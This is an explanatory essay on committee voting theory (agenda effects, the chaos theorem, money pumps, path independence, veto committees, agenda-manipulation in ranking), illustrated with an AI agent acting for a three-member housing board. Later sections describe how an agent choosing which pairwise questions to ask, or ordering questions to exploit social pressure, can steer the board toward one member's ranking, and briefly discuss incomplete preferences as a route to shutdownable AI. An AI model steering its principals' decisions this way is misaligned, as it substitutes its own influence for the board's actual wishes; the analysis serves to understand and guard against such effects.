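The successive procedure gives much less protection. Horan reports that Miller showed that strategic voting in this procedure leads to some option in the top cycle, which could be any of the four on the board's longer list. If the agenda is solar, lift, roof, heating, for example, the roof would win if the board got as far as the last two jobs. A majority prefers the lift to the roof, so it would accept the lift if that came up. Ana and Ben both prefer solar to the lift, so they accept solar in the first round. Although all three members have looked ahead correctly, they get solar, which they all like less than the heating.

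Horan notes a further problem. A series of majority votes treats all voters alike, but with more than two options it can't treat all options alike. When members vote strategically, the amendment procedure always disadvantages one option, which wins only if it beats every other option. The successive procedure disadvantages two options in this way. Rearranging the questions therefore won't give the board a procedure that favours no job.

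### Dividing a budget

Cycles are more common when a committee divides something up. Suppose the agent has 100 hours to spend on the members' own requests, and each member wants as many hours as possible. The board starts by giving Ana and Ben 50 hours each and Chen none, written (50, 50, 0).

Somebody proposes (60, 0, 40). Ana gains 10 hours and Chen gains 40, so the proposal passes by 2 to 1. The next proposal is (0, 10, 90). Ben gains 10 hours and Chen gains 50, so it passes too. In two votes, Chen has gone from 0 hours to 90, and Ana, who voted for the first change, has none.

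Ana and Ben could now vote to return to (50, 50, 0), which would complete a cycle. But if the only alternative on the agenda is (20, 20, 0), which wastes 60 hours, they both prefer it to what they have. After three majority votes, Ana and Ben would then each have 30 hours fewer than at the start and Chen would be back at zero, so nobody would be better off.

A majority can overturn any division of the hours, because at least one member always has some hours and the other two can vote to take them and share them out. The board's preferences over the repair jobs happened to form a cycle, but here the problem arises because all three members want the same hours.

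In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that if no plan beats all the others, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other. The theorem assumes that plans differ in at least two respects, so each plan is a point in a space with two or more dimensions. Each member has a favourite point and prefers plans closer to it. All members vote sincerely, and the majority decides between two plans at a time. Norman Schofield proved a related result for a wider class of preferences in 1978, and the McKelvey-Schofield theorem is often called the chaos theorem.

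The condition that no plan beats all the others usually holds. Suppose the favourite points of Ana, Ben and Chen form a triangle. If a plan doesn't lie on the line through Ana's and Ben's favourites, they can move it directly towards that line, which brings it closer to both of them. The same is true of the other two pairs. Since no point lies on all three lines, some pair can always outvote the third member and change the plan. A plan that beats all the others exists only if the three favourites lie on a single line, in which case the middle one wins.

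McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, later dropped the assumption about distance. He assumed only that members have continuous utility functions, meaning that a tiny change in a plan never causes a jump in how much a member likes it, and that no two members have the same preferences over any small region. Virtually every plan then belongs to a single cycle, so an agenda can lead to nearly any of them, including plans that every member likes less than some alternative.

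The theorem proves that a path exists, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it or that a committee will sit through it. A path to an extreme plan may need many votes, and whoever designs it has to know the members' preferences well. The theorem also assumes that members accept each small gain without asking where the next vote will lead. Ana would probably have hesitated to accept (60, 0, 40) if she had expected (0, 10, 90) to follow.

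### Why committees are more stable than this

Committees mostly don't keep reversing their decisions, as they would if majority rule were as unstable as the theorem allows. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that the geometry is part of the explanation. In McKelvey's setting, a series of votes can move a plan towards the centre of the members' favourites much more easily than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end in the central area, even though other agendas could in principle lead elsewhere.

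Real preferences may also contain fewer cycles. Bredereck and colleagues took 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and checked which options could win under some agenda if everybody voted sincerely. In the 108 sets with three or four options, the agenda made no difference under the amendment procedure, so one option must have beaten all the others in every set. Random rankings would have produced at least eight or nine sets without such an option. Under the successive procedure, an average of 15.7 per cent of the losing options in these sets could have won with a suitable agenda. In the sets with five or more options, the averages were 3.5 per cent for the amendment procedure and 8.1 per cent for the successive procedure.

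This is good evidence that a board choosing from a short list will rarely run into trouble, particularly if it uses the amendment procedure. It is weaker evidence about budgets, because a list of three or four options leaves out most of the ways to divide a sum of money.

Other explanations point to the rules under which committees work. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers committees that vote on one aspect of a plan at a time. For example, the board might have to decide how much money to keep in reserve and how much the agent may spend without asking. Suppose the members' favourite combinations are these:

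| | Reserve | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | £10,000 | £3,000 |
| Ben | £40,000 | £2,000 |
| Chen | £20,000 | £1,000 |

If the board votes on each amount separately, the median member's favourite wins each time, as it did in the vote on the reserve alone, and the result is a reserve of £20,000 and a limit of £2,000. But a package that changes both amounts might still beat this. If each member prefers packages closer to her favourite, and treats a £10,000 difference in the reserve as equal to a £1,000 difference in the limit, Ana and Ben would both prefer a reserve of £21,000 with a limit of £2,300. The first result therefore lasts only while a rule stops members from proposing a change to both amounts at once.

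Many committees also put the status quo last on the agenda, so the final decision must either be the status quo or beat it by a majority. If the board had kept (50, 50, 0) for the last vote, Chen could not have ended up with 90 hours, because Ana and Ben would both have voted to keep the original division. A committee gets much the same protection if each new proposal has to beat all the earlier ones, not just the latest. Miller, Grofman and Feld study series of votes that avoid cycles in this way. They find that sincere voters reach the same set of outcomes that Banks had found for strategic voters, who anticipate later votes.

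Legislatures also restrict what members may propose and when. Horan mentions rules that require a new proposal to be relevant to one already under discussion, and a Swiss parliamentary rule that puts the most similar proposals first and the most different last. Under a fixed rule like this, the order can still affect the result, but it is harder for someone to choose the order to get the result they want. The board could adopt a similar rule, such as voting on the jobs in order of estimated cost.

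It also matters who makes the proposals. In *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) treat the agenda as the result of the members' own strategic choices. Under the amendment procedure, the outcomes are again those that Banks identified, a much narrower set than the chaos theorem allows.

Two other studies suggest that experienced members have more to fear from an agenda setter than these results might imply. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) observe that much of the reassuring theory covers only the amendment procedure. They find that the agenda has more influence on the result when it can take the other forms that common parliamentary practice permits, even when everybody votes strategically.

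In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the agenda setter has a further advantage. She makes one proposal at a time and can adapt each one to the votes so far, without having to publish an agenda in advance. The members look ahead when they vote, and she can't commit to later proposals. She still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the process starts, provided that the members' preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings, including problems of dividing something up.

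Formal bodies have at least some of the protective rules, but a housing board that runs its business through a group chat may have none. No one has fixed the order of the questions or said when a matter is closed, and whoever writes the next message makes the next proposal. That person has roughly the same freedom as the agenda setter in Ali and colleagues' model. An agent would have it too if it, rather than a member, put the questions to the board.

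### The flying club

There is some evidence that agendas matter in actual committees. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to decide how many aircraft to choose for its new fleet, and of what kinds. Earlier meetings had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. They were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

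A meeting can't compare a few hundred fleets two at a time. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), an earlier article from the same research, points out that groups with many alternatives often narrow them down first, by common consent or on the chair's initiative, and then follow a set procedure for the rest. In the process Plott and Levine studied, each vote was between sets of options. For example, a club might first decide how many aircraft to buy, which eliminates every fleet of any other size, and then choose the models.

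Questions about sets make voting harder to predict, because a member may like some of the options in a set and dislike others. Suppose the board of the building, with its original three jobs, first has to choose between "the roof" and "the machinery", meaning the heating or the lift. Ana votes for the roof and Ben for the machinery. The machinery includes both Chen's favourite job, the lift, and her least favourite, the heating. If she votes for the set that contains her favourite, the machinery wins, and the board then chooses the heating over the lift. If she votes to avoid her last choice, the roof wins immediately. The result therefore depends on how Chen votes when a set contains both, as well as on the agenda.

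Plott and Levine dealt with this by treating each member as choosing at random among several such ways of deciding. This model can't predict how a particular person will vote, but with enough voters it can predict the likely result, so the person who writes the agenda for a large club doesn't need to know what each member will do.

The club's vote is weak evidence by itself. One meeting can go the way an agenda writer hoped for reasons unrelated to the agenda, and the people who reported this result had helped shape the agenda and cared about the outcome. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory experiments with committees and concluded from them that the club's decision can't be dismissed as accidental. They claimed only that, within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control a group's decision. They didn't yet know the limits of that range or the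 exact principles behind the effect.

The early experiments severely restricted what committee members could say to each other, and several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less if people could talk. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with an experiment that encouraged group discussion. The agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose. A board that discusses its repairs before voting may understand the options better, but it can't count on the discussion to cancel out the effect of the voting order.

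## When the order of decisions does not matter

Buchanan argued against Arrow that nobody should expect a group to be rational in the way a person is. If Ana preferred the roof to the heating, the heating to the lift and the lift to the roof, one would suspect she was confused, but the board's majority votes can produce the same cycle even if no member is confused. Arrow replied that a consistent ranking makes the result independent of the path to it. An agent with such a ranking therefore chooses the same job whichever jobs it compares first.

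The dispute changes when one agent acts for the group, because the agent could reverse itself several times in an afternoon and spend the members' money each time. A parliament reverses itself slowly and in public, and each reversal at least gives another faction its turn.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the board has its original three jobs to choose from, and the agent, which has instructions to follow the majority, has booked the roofer. Three firms offer in turn to replace the current booking for a £10 fee, which is too small to change any member's mind.

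| Exchange | Majority in favour | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roof for lift | Ben and Chen | £10 |
| Lift for heating | Ana and Ben | £20 |
| Heating for roof | Ana and Chen | £30 |

The agent now has the booking it started with and £30 less. All three members would have preferred that it never answer the phone, although a majority backed every exchange. Nothing in its instructions prevents a second round, and a hundred rounds would cost £3,000. The firms don't have to be dishonest, since ordinary rebooking fees would have the same effect.

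Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that a money pump shows an agent's preferences to be irrational only if the agent is otherwise rational, knows from the start which offers are coming, and still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The board's agent does not meet these conditions, because it took each offer without asking what came next. If it had known about all three offers, it would have seen that swapping the lift for the heating leads back to the roof. Ben and Chen prefer the lift with £10 in fees to the roof with £30 in fees, so the agent would have stopped at the lift, having paid once for something a majority wanted.

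Thornley adds in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The example therefore doesn't refute Buchanan, but it gives the board a practical reason not to let an agent follow majorities one exchange at a time.

The board could forbid the agent to go back to a job it has given up. If the agent started from the roof, it would switch to the lift, then to the heating, and stop there, having lost £20. If it started from the lift, it would stop at the roof. The ban limits the loss, but which job gets done still depends on where the agent starts.

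### Plott's condition

Arrow asked for a ranking in order to get independence from the path. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied what happens if a group asks for path independence directly. Write C(S) for the options that a choice function allows from a set S, and S ∪ T for everything that is in S or T or both. A choice function is path independent if, for all sets S and T,

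C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) = C(S ∪ T).

Suppose the committee divides the options into two groups, makes a shortlist from each, and chooses from the combined shortlists. However it divides the options, the result has to be the same as if it had considered them all at once.

The board's majorities fail this test, since the job that wins depends on which two the committee compares first.

Choosing the top of a ranking is path independent, but some path-independent choice functions don't come from any ranking. Plott gave an example of this kind. Suppose a committee allows either job when it has any two of the roof, the heating and the lift, but allows only the roof or the heating when it has all three. If these choices came from a ranking, the pairwise choices would mean that all three jobs were tied, so the committee would also allow the lift when it has all three. The order of comparison still makes no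 difference, because comparing two of the jobs first eliminates neither, and the committee always ends up choosing from all three.

A two-person committee could produce this pattern without choosing arbitrarily. Suppose one member ranks the jobs roof, lift, heating and the other ranks them heating, lift, roof, and they shortlist every job that is either member's favourite among those available. The lift is shortlisted from either pair that includes it, because one member prefers it to the other job. It is not shortlisted from the full list, because one member's favourite is then the roof and the other's is the heating.

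The same shortlisting rule works for any committee. A member's favourite from the whole list is also her favourite in whichever part contains it, so it reaches the second stage, where she still prefers it to everything else. On the board's longer list, the rule allows the roof, the heating and the lift. It excludes the solar panels, which nobody ranks first because everybody prefers the heating.

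Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the shortlisting rule. The rule handles every preference profile, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and settles each pair of jobs using only the members' views of those two. It lacks only a collective ranking, which path independence doesn't require. The drawback is that the rule removed only one of the agent's four options.

### Groups with veto power

Path independence severely limits the search for a rule that leaves fewer options, because it makes the group's strict preferences between pairs transitive, even though its ties may not be. Suppose the rule selects only the roof from roof and heating, and only the heating from heating and lift. If the committee considers all three jobs and compares the heating with the lift first, the roof and the heating remain, and it selects the roof. If it compares the roof with the heating first, the roof and the lift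 remain, and it must again select only the roof because the order cannot change the result.

The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by letting a group's indifference be intransitive. A committee could then be indifferent between repairing the roof and the heating, and between the heating and the lift, but not between the roof and the lift. Allan Gibbard worked out the consequences in 1969, though his work appeared in a journal only much later. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) proves that if Arrow's other conditions remain, every such rule is a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a measure. Under such a rule, a particular set of members get their way whenever they all agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they disagree.

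The board's original rankings show why. Suppose Ana and Ben can together carry any issue, and so can Ana and Chen. Ana and Chen put the roof above the heating, and Ana and Ben put the heating above the lift. The board must then put the roof above the lift, although Ben and Chen both prefer the lift. Ana has won alone on this pair, and a longer argument extends her power to the other pairs. In general, if two groups can each carry any issue, so can their shared members alone. Repeating this step leads to a group that cannot be made any smaller without losing that power. Each of its members has a veto, because if the rest could win against her, a smaller group would have the same power.

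For the board, this leaves seven oligarchies. In three of them one member is a dictator, in three others two members ignore the third, and in the seventh every member has a veto. Only the seventh treats the members equally, and it produces the same pairwise ties as the shortlisting rule.

Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes the problem mainly to independence combined with a requirement he calls fixity. Fixity requires the same group preference relation to determine every choice, whatever options are available. Plott's example violates fixity because the choices between pairs don't predict the choice from three. But those pairwise choices still have transitive strict preferences, so they fall under Gibbard's theorem. Blair, Bordes and colleagues (1976), in *Impossibility theorems without collective rationality*, showed that Arrow-type results still hold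 when a group's choices needn't come from a ranking.

Replacing path independence with the weaker requirement that a group's strict preferences contain no cycles doesn't remove the vetoes either. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, keep Arrow's conditions on domain, independence and unanimity and show that, when there are more options than people, somebody can veto some minimum number of the decisions between pairs of options. That minimum depends on how many options and people there are. The theorem applies even to a board of three with four options. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, quote Amartya Sen's verdict that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another" as long as a group's choices must show some regularity.

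Brandt and Harrenstein show that path independence combines two conditions, and they propose giving up the first. It requires that an option the group chooses from a long list also be among its choices from any shorter list that contains it. Even much weaker versions of this condition lead to impossibility results like Arrow's. The second condition requires that the group's chosen set stay the same when it removes only options it didn't choose. Several known majority-based rules meet this condition and all of Arrow's other requirements except a collective ranking.

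One such rule picks the majority's favourite from any two of the board's original jobs and keeps all three when they form a cycle. It breaks the first condition, since the lift is on the shortlist of three but drops off when the heating is the only other option. Under this kind of rule, the board's choice wouldn't change if a firm withdrew an offer the board had already rejected. But the board would still have to consider all the options together, because comparing them in stages could again favour whichever job came last.

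### When the agent has to pick one job

A shortlist may be enough for a committee that will meet again, but an agent with one budget has to book somebody. Suppose, then, that the choice function always selects exactly one option and is also path independent. Let x be the option it selects from a set S, and let y be any other option in S. Adding y to S changes nothing, because y is already there. By path independence,

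C(S) = C(S ∪ {y}) = C({x} ∪ {y}),

so x is also the choice when only x and y are available. The option selected from S thus beats every other option in S one-on-one. Every pair has a winner, and by the earlier argument those wins are transitive. The pairwise choices therefore form a strict ranking, and the agent always selects the highest-ranked option available.

Plott's condition therefore offers a way around Arrow's theorem only if the rule allows ties. Suppose a rule must give the agent a single path-independent choice for every profile of members' preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and decide between two jobs using only the members' preferences between those two. Such a rule meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem, so it makes one member a dictator.

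Adding a tie-break doesn't avoid this. Suppose the board tells its agent to follow the members when they agree and otherwise to take the cheaper job. Without the roof, suppose the solar panels are cheapest, followed by the lift and then the heating. All three members prefer the heating to the solar panels, but they disagree about whether the lift is better than either of the others. An agent that applied the rule to each new offer could start with the heating, switch to the cheaper lift, and then switch to the even cheaper solar panels, which every member likes less than the heating. The board can prevent this by telling the agent to shortlist from the full list before considering cost. The shortlist is then the heating and the lift, so the agent takes the lift. If another offer arrives, it has to start again from the full list.

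The board could also give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, the heating scores 6, the roof 5, the lift 4 and the solar panels 3. An agent that calculates this ranking once and keeps it will choose the same job whatever order the firms phone in. However, the order of the other three jobs depends on the solar panels being included, because without them those three tie.

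### A committee that moves only when nobody objects

Another approach is to let the committee keep what it has whenever its members disagree. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, developed this idea in *Why Subagents?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is a committee of two that must agree unanimously to change its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

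Wentworth calls such preferences incomplete. They differ from indifference because an indifferent committee would swap the toppings back and forth as long as swapping was free, while the veto committee refuses both swaps.

On the board's four-option list, the members agree only that the heating is better than the solar panels. If the agent has a contract for solar panels and somebody offers the heating, it moves to the heating and stays there. If it starts with the lift or the roof, it keeps that option, because Chen vetoes every alternative to the lift and Ana vetoes every alternative to the roof.

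Nobody can lead this agent round a cycle, because every member approves every exchange and so no series of exchanges can leave any of them worse off. Wentworth also showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite number of outcomes match those of some committee that requires unanimity. The smallest such committee may have fewer members than the real one. For example, if one member ranked the jobs roof, lift, heating, solar and another ranked them heating, solar, lift, roof, the two would behave exactly as Ana, Ben and Chen do.

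He concluded that a committee of utility maximisers could replace the single utility maximiser in most places where theorists use one, including models of human beings. His main example was financial markets, where traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off and never vote to redistribute their wealth. Two markets that look the same from outside can behave differently later because wealth passed to different traders in each. The market has no single utility function, but this doesn't make it exploitable.

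For a repair budget, however, dependence on the past can mean that the choice of repair depends on who phones first. Suppose the board has no contract yet, and all three members prefer any repair to none. If the lift firm makes the first offer, the agent accepts it and never switches to another job. If the roofer phones first, the agent has the roof repaired. The first job offered wins here, whereas under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, the last job to enter the vote won because the board's majority preferences formed a cycle.

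The model also leaves open what the agent does when it has nothing and receives two offers at once. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised this with the pizza example, asking how close a mushroom pizza has to come before the committee "has" it. Wentworth replied that the preferences leave such choices open, so the answer depends on the system's internal workings. This is acceptable in a theory of markets, where trading arrangements fill the gap, but the board would have to supply a further rule. Another commenter argued that most of the model's results come from the requirement of unanimity and that the idea of subagents adds little. Wentworth largely agreed.

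### Gains that the vetoes prevent

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew the claim that nothing is wrong with such preferences. He credits Nate Soares with persuading him that members of a veto committee can all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

The board's longer list fits his argument. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent will be holding a solar contract when the lift firm makes the only offer. Ana and Ben would veto that exchange. There is a 75 per cent chance that it will be holding a lift contract when the heating firm makes the only offer, which Chen would veto. The board can choose among these arrangements before it knows which will happen:

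| Agreement | Solar | Lift | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their veto | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Nobody uses a veto | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Ana and Ben waive theirs; Chen waives hers with probability one-third | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Chen may well refuse the second arrangement, because it cuts her chance of getting the lift from 75 to 25 per cent. The third leaves that chance unchanged and replaces the solar panels with the heating. All three members prefer the heating, so they all gain, however strong or weak their preferences are.

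Such a contract is available whenever a committee prefers one option to a second and has no preference between a third option and either of them. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, a committee that keeps making these improvements will stop only when its preferences fit a single utility function. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the members bargain using the strength of their preferences and the offers they expect, and Arrow's framework leaves out both.

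The argument has limits, several of which the post acknowledges. It assumes that the members expect the same distribution of offers, although bets or insurance might help if they don't. It also assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on each exchange, which is odd in a person but makes sense if a designer sets the system's preferences in advance. Finally, the exchanges must be possible. If the firm has already repaired the lift, Chen's promise to waive her veto has no value, because no one can exchange that repair for a heating repair.

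Interest in this argument came partly from AI safety. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences to make them easier to shut down, and the proposal might not work if such systems had a reason to complete their preferences.

One reply is that the problem comes from judging each exchange separately. Suppose the agent holds the solar contract and knows that the lift firm will make an offer, followed by the heating firm. Under the veto rule, the agent keeps the solar contract because Ana and Ben reject exchanging it for the lift. An agent that compared whole plans would accept the lift and then exchange it for the heating, as everybody would want. It could also refuse any option the board likes less than one the agent has already given up. If it had exchanged the heating for the lift, it would then turn down the solar panels. Neither precaution requires the board to decide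 whether it prefers the heating or the lift.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule for agents that compare plans. It also derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off. In the paper, an agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it meets the stronger standard of opportunism if it also never passes up a sure gain. The veto board meets only the first standard.

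Critics doubt that such an agent's preferences stay incomplete. They worry about trammelling, in which an agent's efforts to avoid losses gradually restrict its choices until it behaves as if it had a full ranking. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that Petersen's rule only "frontloads" this process, so that it happens when the agent first picks its plan. If so, the board's agent would decide between the lift and the heating at the start, without asking anybody.

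Uncertainty about outcomes causes further difficulty. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* starts from the principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another if the other never does worse. It argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle violates transitivity, which exposes the agent to a more serious money pump than incompleteness does. A rule that is safe when the agent knows what each contractor will deliver may therefore be unsafe when a repair can fail.

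The replies are strongest when the agent can foresee the offers it will receive. If it can't, missing the heating is bad luck, much like not buying a lottery ticket that would have won, and gives the agent no reason to change its preferences. But the board writes the agent's instructions and may know that lift firms usually phone before heating firms. It can guard against the problem in advance, either by trading vetoes or by telling the agent to hold every offer until a fixed date and then compare them.

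## When the agent chooses which questions the committee answers

An agent that holds every offer until a fixed date still has to find out how the board ranks them. The easiest way is to ask the board to compare two at a time. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), research on aligning AI with people's values typically relies on such comparisons because it is usually too demanding to ask people to report their utilities directly. Somebody has to choose the pairs, and if the board's agent does, it sets the agenda.

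This matters when the agent doesn't ask about every pair. Once it has learnt that the board prefers the roof to the heating and the heating to the lift, it may conclude without asking that the board prefers the roof to the lift. That inference would be safe for one consistent person, but it is wrong for this board, because Ben and Chen prefer the lift to the roof.

### A chair who picks the pairs

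Curello and Sinander's *Agenda-Manipulation in Ranking* (2023) studies a committee that ranks options by voting on pairs chosen by its chair. Boards meet too rarely to make every decision themselves, so they set priorities and leave the rest to an executive. In the model, a committee with an odd number of members ranks all the options, and an executive later takes the highest-ranked option that proves feasible. To produce the ranking, the chair repeatedly picks two options that haven't been ranked against each other, and the members vote on which to place higher. Transitivity applies after each vote, so the chair can't call a vote on two options whose order already follows from earlier votes. The process ends when every pair has an order.

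The chair has no vote. She has her own ranking of the options, but she doesn't know how any vote will go.

Curello and Sinander's chair is a human who runs meetings, so applying the model to an AI agent that questions its principals is an interpretation. They come close to this interpretation in a 2020 version of the paper, where they suggest that the chair could also be the "crafty advisor" of a single leader with inconsistent judgements, as Cardinal Wolsey was to Henry VIII. Such an advisor steers the leader by choosing which comparisons to put to him. An agent that learns one user's preferences from pairwise questions is in the same position. The board's agent has a further advantage because it is also the executive and can find out which contractors are available before it asks anything.

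The chair can reach a ranking if and only if each option in it would beat the one directly below it in a majority vote. No option lies between two neighbours in a ranking, so their order can't follow from transitivity and the members must have voted on them. If the majorities contain no cycle, only one ranking meets this condition. On the board, three of the six possible rankings meet it. These are the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chen, so whoever chooses the pairs also chooses which member's ranking the agent will follow.

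### Insertion sort

Curello and Sinander recommend that a chair who knows nothing about the members' preferences use insertion sort, a standard algorithm for sorting lists.

1. Call a vote between the chair's two least favourite options.
2. Take her next least favourite and put it to a vote against the option at the top of the ranking so far.
3. If it wins, it goes on top. If it loses, put it against the second option, then the third, until it wins or reaches the bottom.
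4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining option, finishing with her favourite.

Suppose the board's chair ranks the jobs lift, heating, roof.

| Vote | Winner | Ranking so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heating against roof | Roof, with Ana and Chen | Roof, heating |
| Lift against roof | Lift, with Ben and Chen | Lift, roof, heating |

The ranking is now complete, with the chair's favourite at the top. Ana and Ben would have put the heating above the lift, but the committee never holds that vote. With three options, these are the same votes that the amendment procedure holds when the chair's favourite is entered last. For longer lists, Curello and Sinander show that running the amendment procedure repeatedly, first for the top place, then for the second and so on, produces the same ranking as insertion sort.

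The method works because it ranks A above B whenever the chair and the majority both prefer A to B. In that case, B is already in the ranking when A is added. A is then compared with the ranked options from the top down and placed above the first one it beats. Since A beats B, that option is either B or one ranked above B, so A ends up above B.

Any other ranking the chair could have reached must contain two neighbours, say C directly above D, that insertion sort put in the opposite order. Since C and D are neighbours in a reachable ranking, the majority prefers C to D. If the chair also preferred C to D, insertion sort would have put C above D. So she prefers D to C, and the other ranking is worse for her on that pair.

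### How well an ignorant chair can do

One ranking is more aligned with the chair's preferences than another if it matches her order on every pair that the other matches, and on at least one more. With the more aligned ranking, whichever options prove feasible, the executive picks one the chair likes at least as much as the one it would have picked under the other ranking. A strategy is regret-free if, however the members vote, the chair could not have reached a more aligned ranking. Insertion sort is regret-free, so a chair who uses it without knowing how members will vote does as well, in this sense, as one who knows every vote in advance.

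This claim is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the chair ranks the jobs on the board's longer list solar, heating, roof, lift. Under insertion sort, the lift beats the roof and the heating beats the lift. The solar panels then lose to the heating but beat the lift, so the final ranking is heating, solar, lift, roof. A chair who knew the members' preferences could have called votes on solar against lift, lift against roof, and roof against heating, and obtained the ranking solar, lift, roof, heating. That ranking puts her favourite first but agrees with her on fewer of the other pairs. Neither ranking is therefore more aligned than the other, and the chair who didn't know the preferences has no regret in the technical sense. However, if she sells solar panels and cares only about first place, she has lost a contract because she didn't know them.

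Curello and Sinander also prove that a strategy is regret-free exactly when it avoids two errors, which they call missing an opportunity and taking a risk. The chair who ranks lift, heating, roof illustrates both.

Suppose another board has just voted for the heating over the roof. She should next call a vote between the lift and the heating, because if the lift wins, it also ranks above the roof without a separate vote. If she calls a vote between the lift and the roof instead, she loses that opportunity.

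On the actual board, the roof has just beaten the heating, and calling a vote between the lift and the heating would be a risk. The heating would win, which would also put the lift below the roof, although a majority prefers the lift to the roof. The final ranking would be roof, heating, lift, the reverse of the chair's order.

A chair who has made neither error so far can always find a next vote that avoids both, so she doesn't need to plan further ahead. Several strategies avoid both errors. For example, she could start with the lift against the heating, which the heating wins, and then call the lift against the roof. This gives the ranking heating, lift, roof, which is also free of regret. Insertion sort is distinctive in giving priority to placing her favourite as high as possible, then her second favourite, and so on.

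### Members who react to earlier votes

These results assume that a vote between two options has the same outcome whenever it is held. Curello and Sinander call this assumption the main limitation of their analysis. They think it is reasonable for the US Congress, where most evidence suggests that members don't vote strategically, but say it is unclear whether it is reasonable for small committees.

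If Ana guesses the chair's plan, she can vote for the heating in the first round. The heating then beats the roof and the lift, and the lift beats the roof, so the ranking changes from lift, roof, heating to heating, lift, roof. Ana gains if all three jobs are feasible, since she prefers the heating to the lift. But if no lift engineer is available, the agent repairs the heating instead of the roof, her favourite. Curello and Sinander prove that insincere voting can never give a member a ranking that is more aligned with her preferences, and that it always carries some risk of a less aligned one. This gives members a good reason to vote sincerely when they can't tell which options will be feasible, but Ana has no such reason if she knows that all three firms are free.

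Strategic voting wouldn't necessarily protect the board. In Ali and colleagues' model, the agenda setter gets her favourite outcome even though all the members look ahead.

Members may also influence one another's votes. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) considers groups in which social pressure makes public votes differ from private ones. If Chen tends to give way after losing a vote in the group chat, an agent could affect her later answers by first asking a question on which she is bound to be outvoted. Asking each member privately and withholding the results until the end would remove most of this effect.

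The chair's influence also depends on how often cycles occur. Curello and Sinander cite a survey of 127 elections that found a cycle in 29 per cent of them, and in 59 per cent of the 32 elections with 25 voters or fewer. These figures seem to conflict with the results of Bredereck and colleagues, who found an option that beat all the others in each of their short lists. Part of the difference may arise because a cycle can occur below first place. Such a cycle affects a committee that wants its agent to work down a list, but not one that wants a single winner.

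### An agent with no favourite

Curello and Sinander's chair has her own preferences, but an agent may have no preference among the jobs and ask its questions in whatever order is convenient. The order still affects the ranking, because any two of the board's three majority results form a chain. The agent therefore has a complete ranking after two questions and never asks the third.

| Question the agent skips | Ranking it arrives at |
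|---|---|
| Lift against roof | Roof, heating, lift |
| Roof against heating | Heating, lift, roof |
| Heating against lift | Lift, roof, heating |

An agent that takes the pairs in alphabetical order asks about heating and lift, then heating and roof, and ends up with Ana's ranking. An agent that follows the order of the jobs on the board's rating form asks about roof and heating, then roof and lift, and ends up with Chen's. Neither agent favours anyone, and neither has any sign that something is wrong, because any two answers from a cycle of three are consistent with each other.

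The longer the list, the more an agent gains by skipping questions. Ten jobs make 45 pairs, but merge sort, another standard sorting method, never needs more than 25 comparisons. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* argues that asking everybody about every pair soon becomes impractical, and that a voting scheme should pick the most informative comparisons and stop once it has a reliable estimate of the consensus. But sorting methods skip questions by assuming that the answers fit a single ranking. Every method gives the same list if that assumption holds, but otherwise the agent's choice of method can change the list, just as the order of votes on an agenda can change what a committee decides.

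The agent can save questions without making that assumption about the board by sorting each member's preferences separately and then counting majorities. If a member's ranking is transitive, the order in which the agent questions her can't change it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) relies on this to find a voter's least preferred option. Its method takes the options in an arbitrary order and carries the loser of each comparison into the next, so it needs one question fewer than there are options.

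With three members and ten jobs, merge sort needs at most 75 answers whether the agent sorts each member's preferences or the board's majority votes. Only sorting each member's preferences gives the agent the majority result for all 45 pairs of jobs, so it has little reason to use another method unless a member's own preferences are inconsistent.

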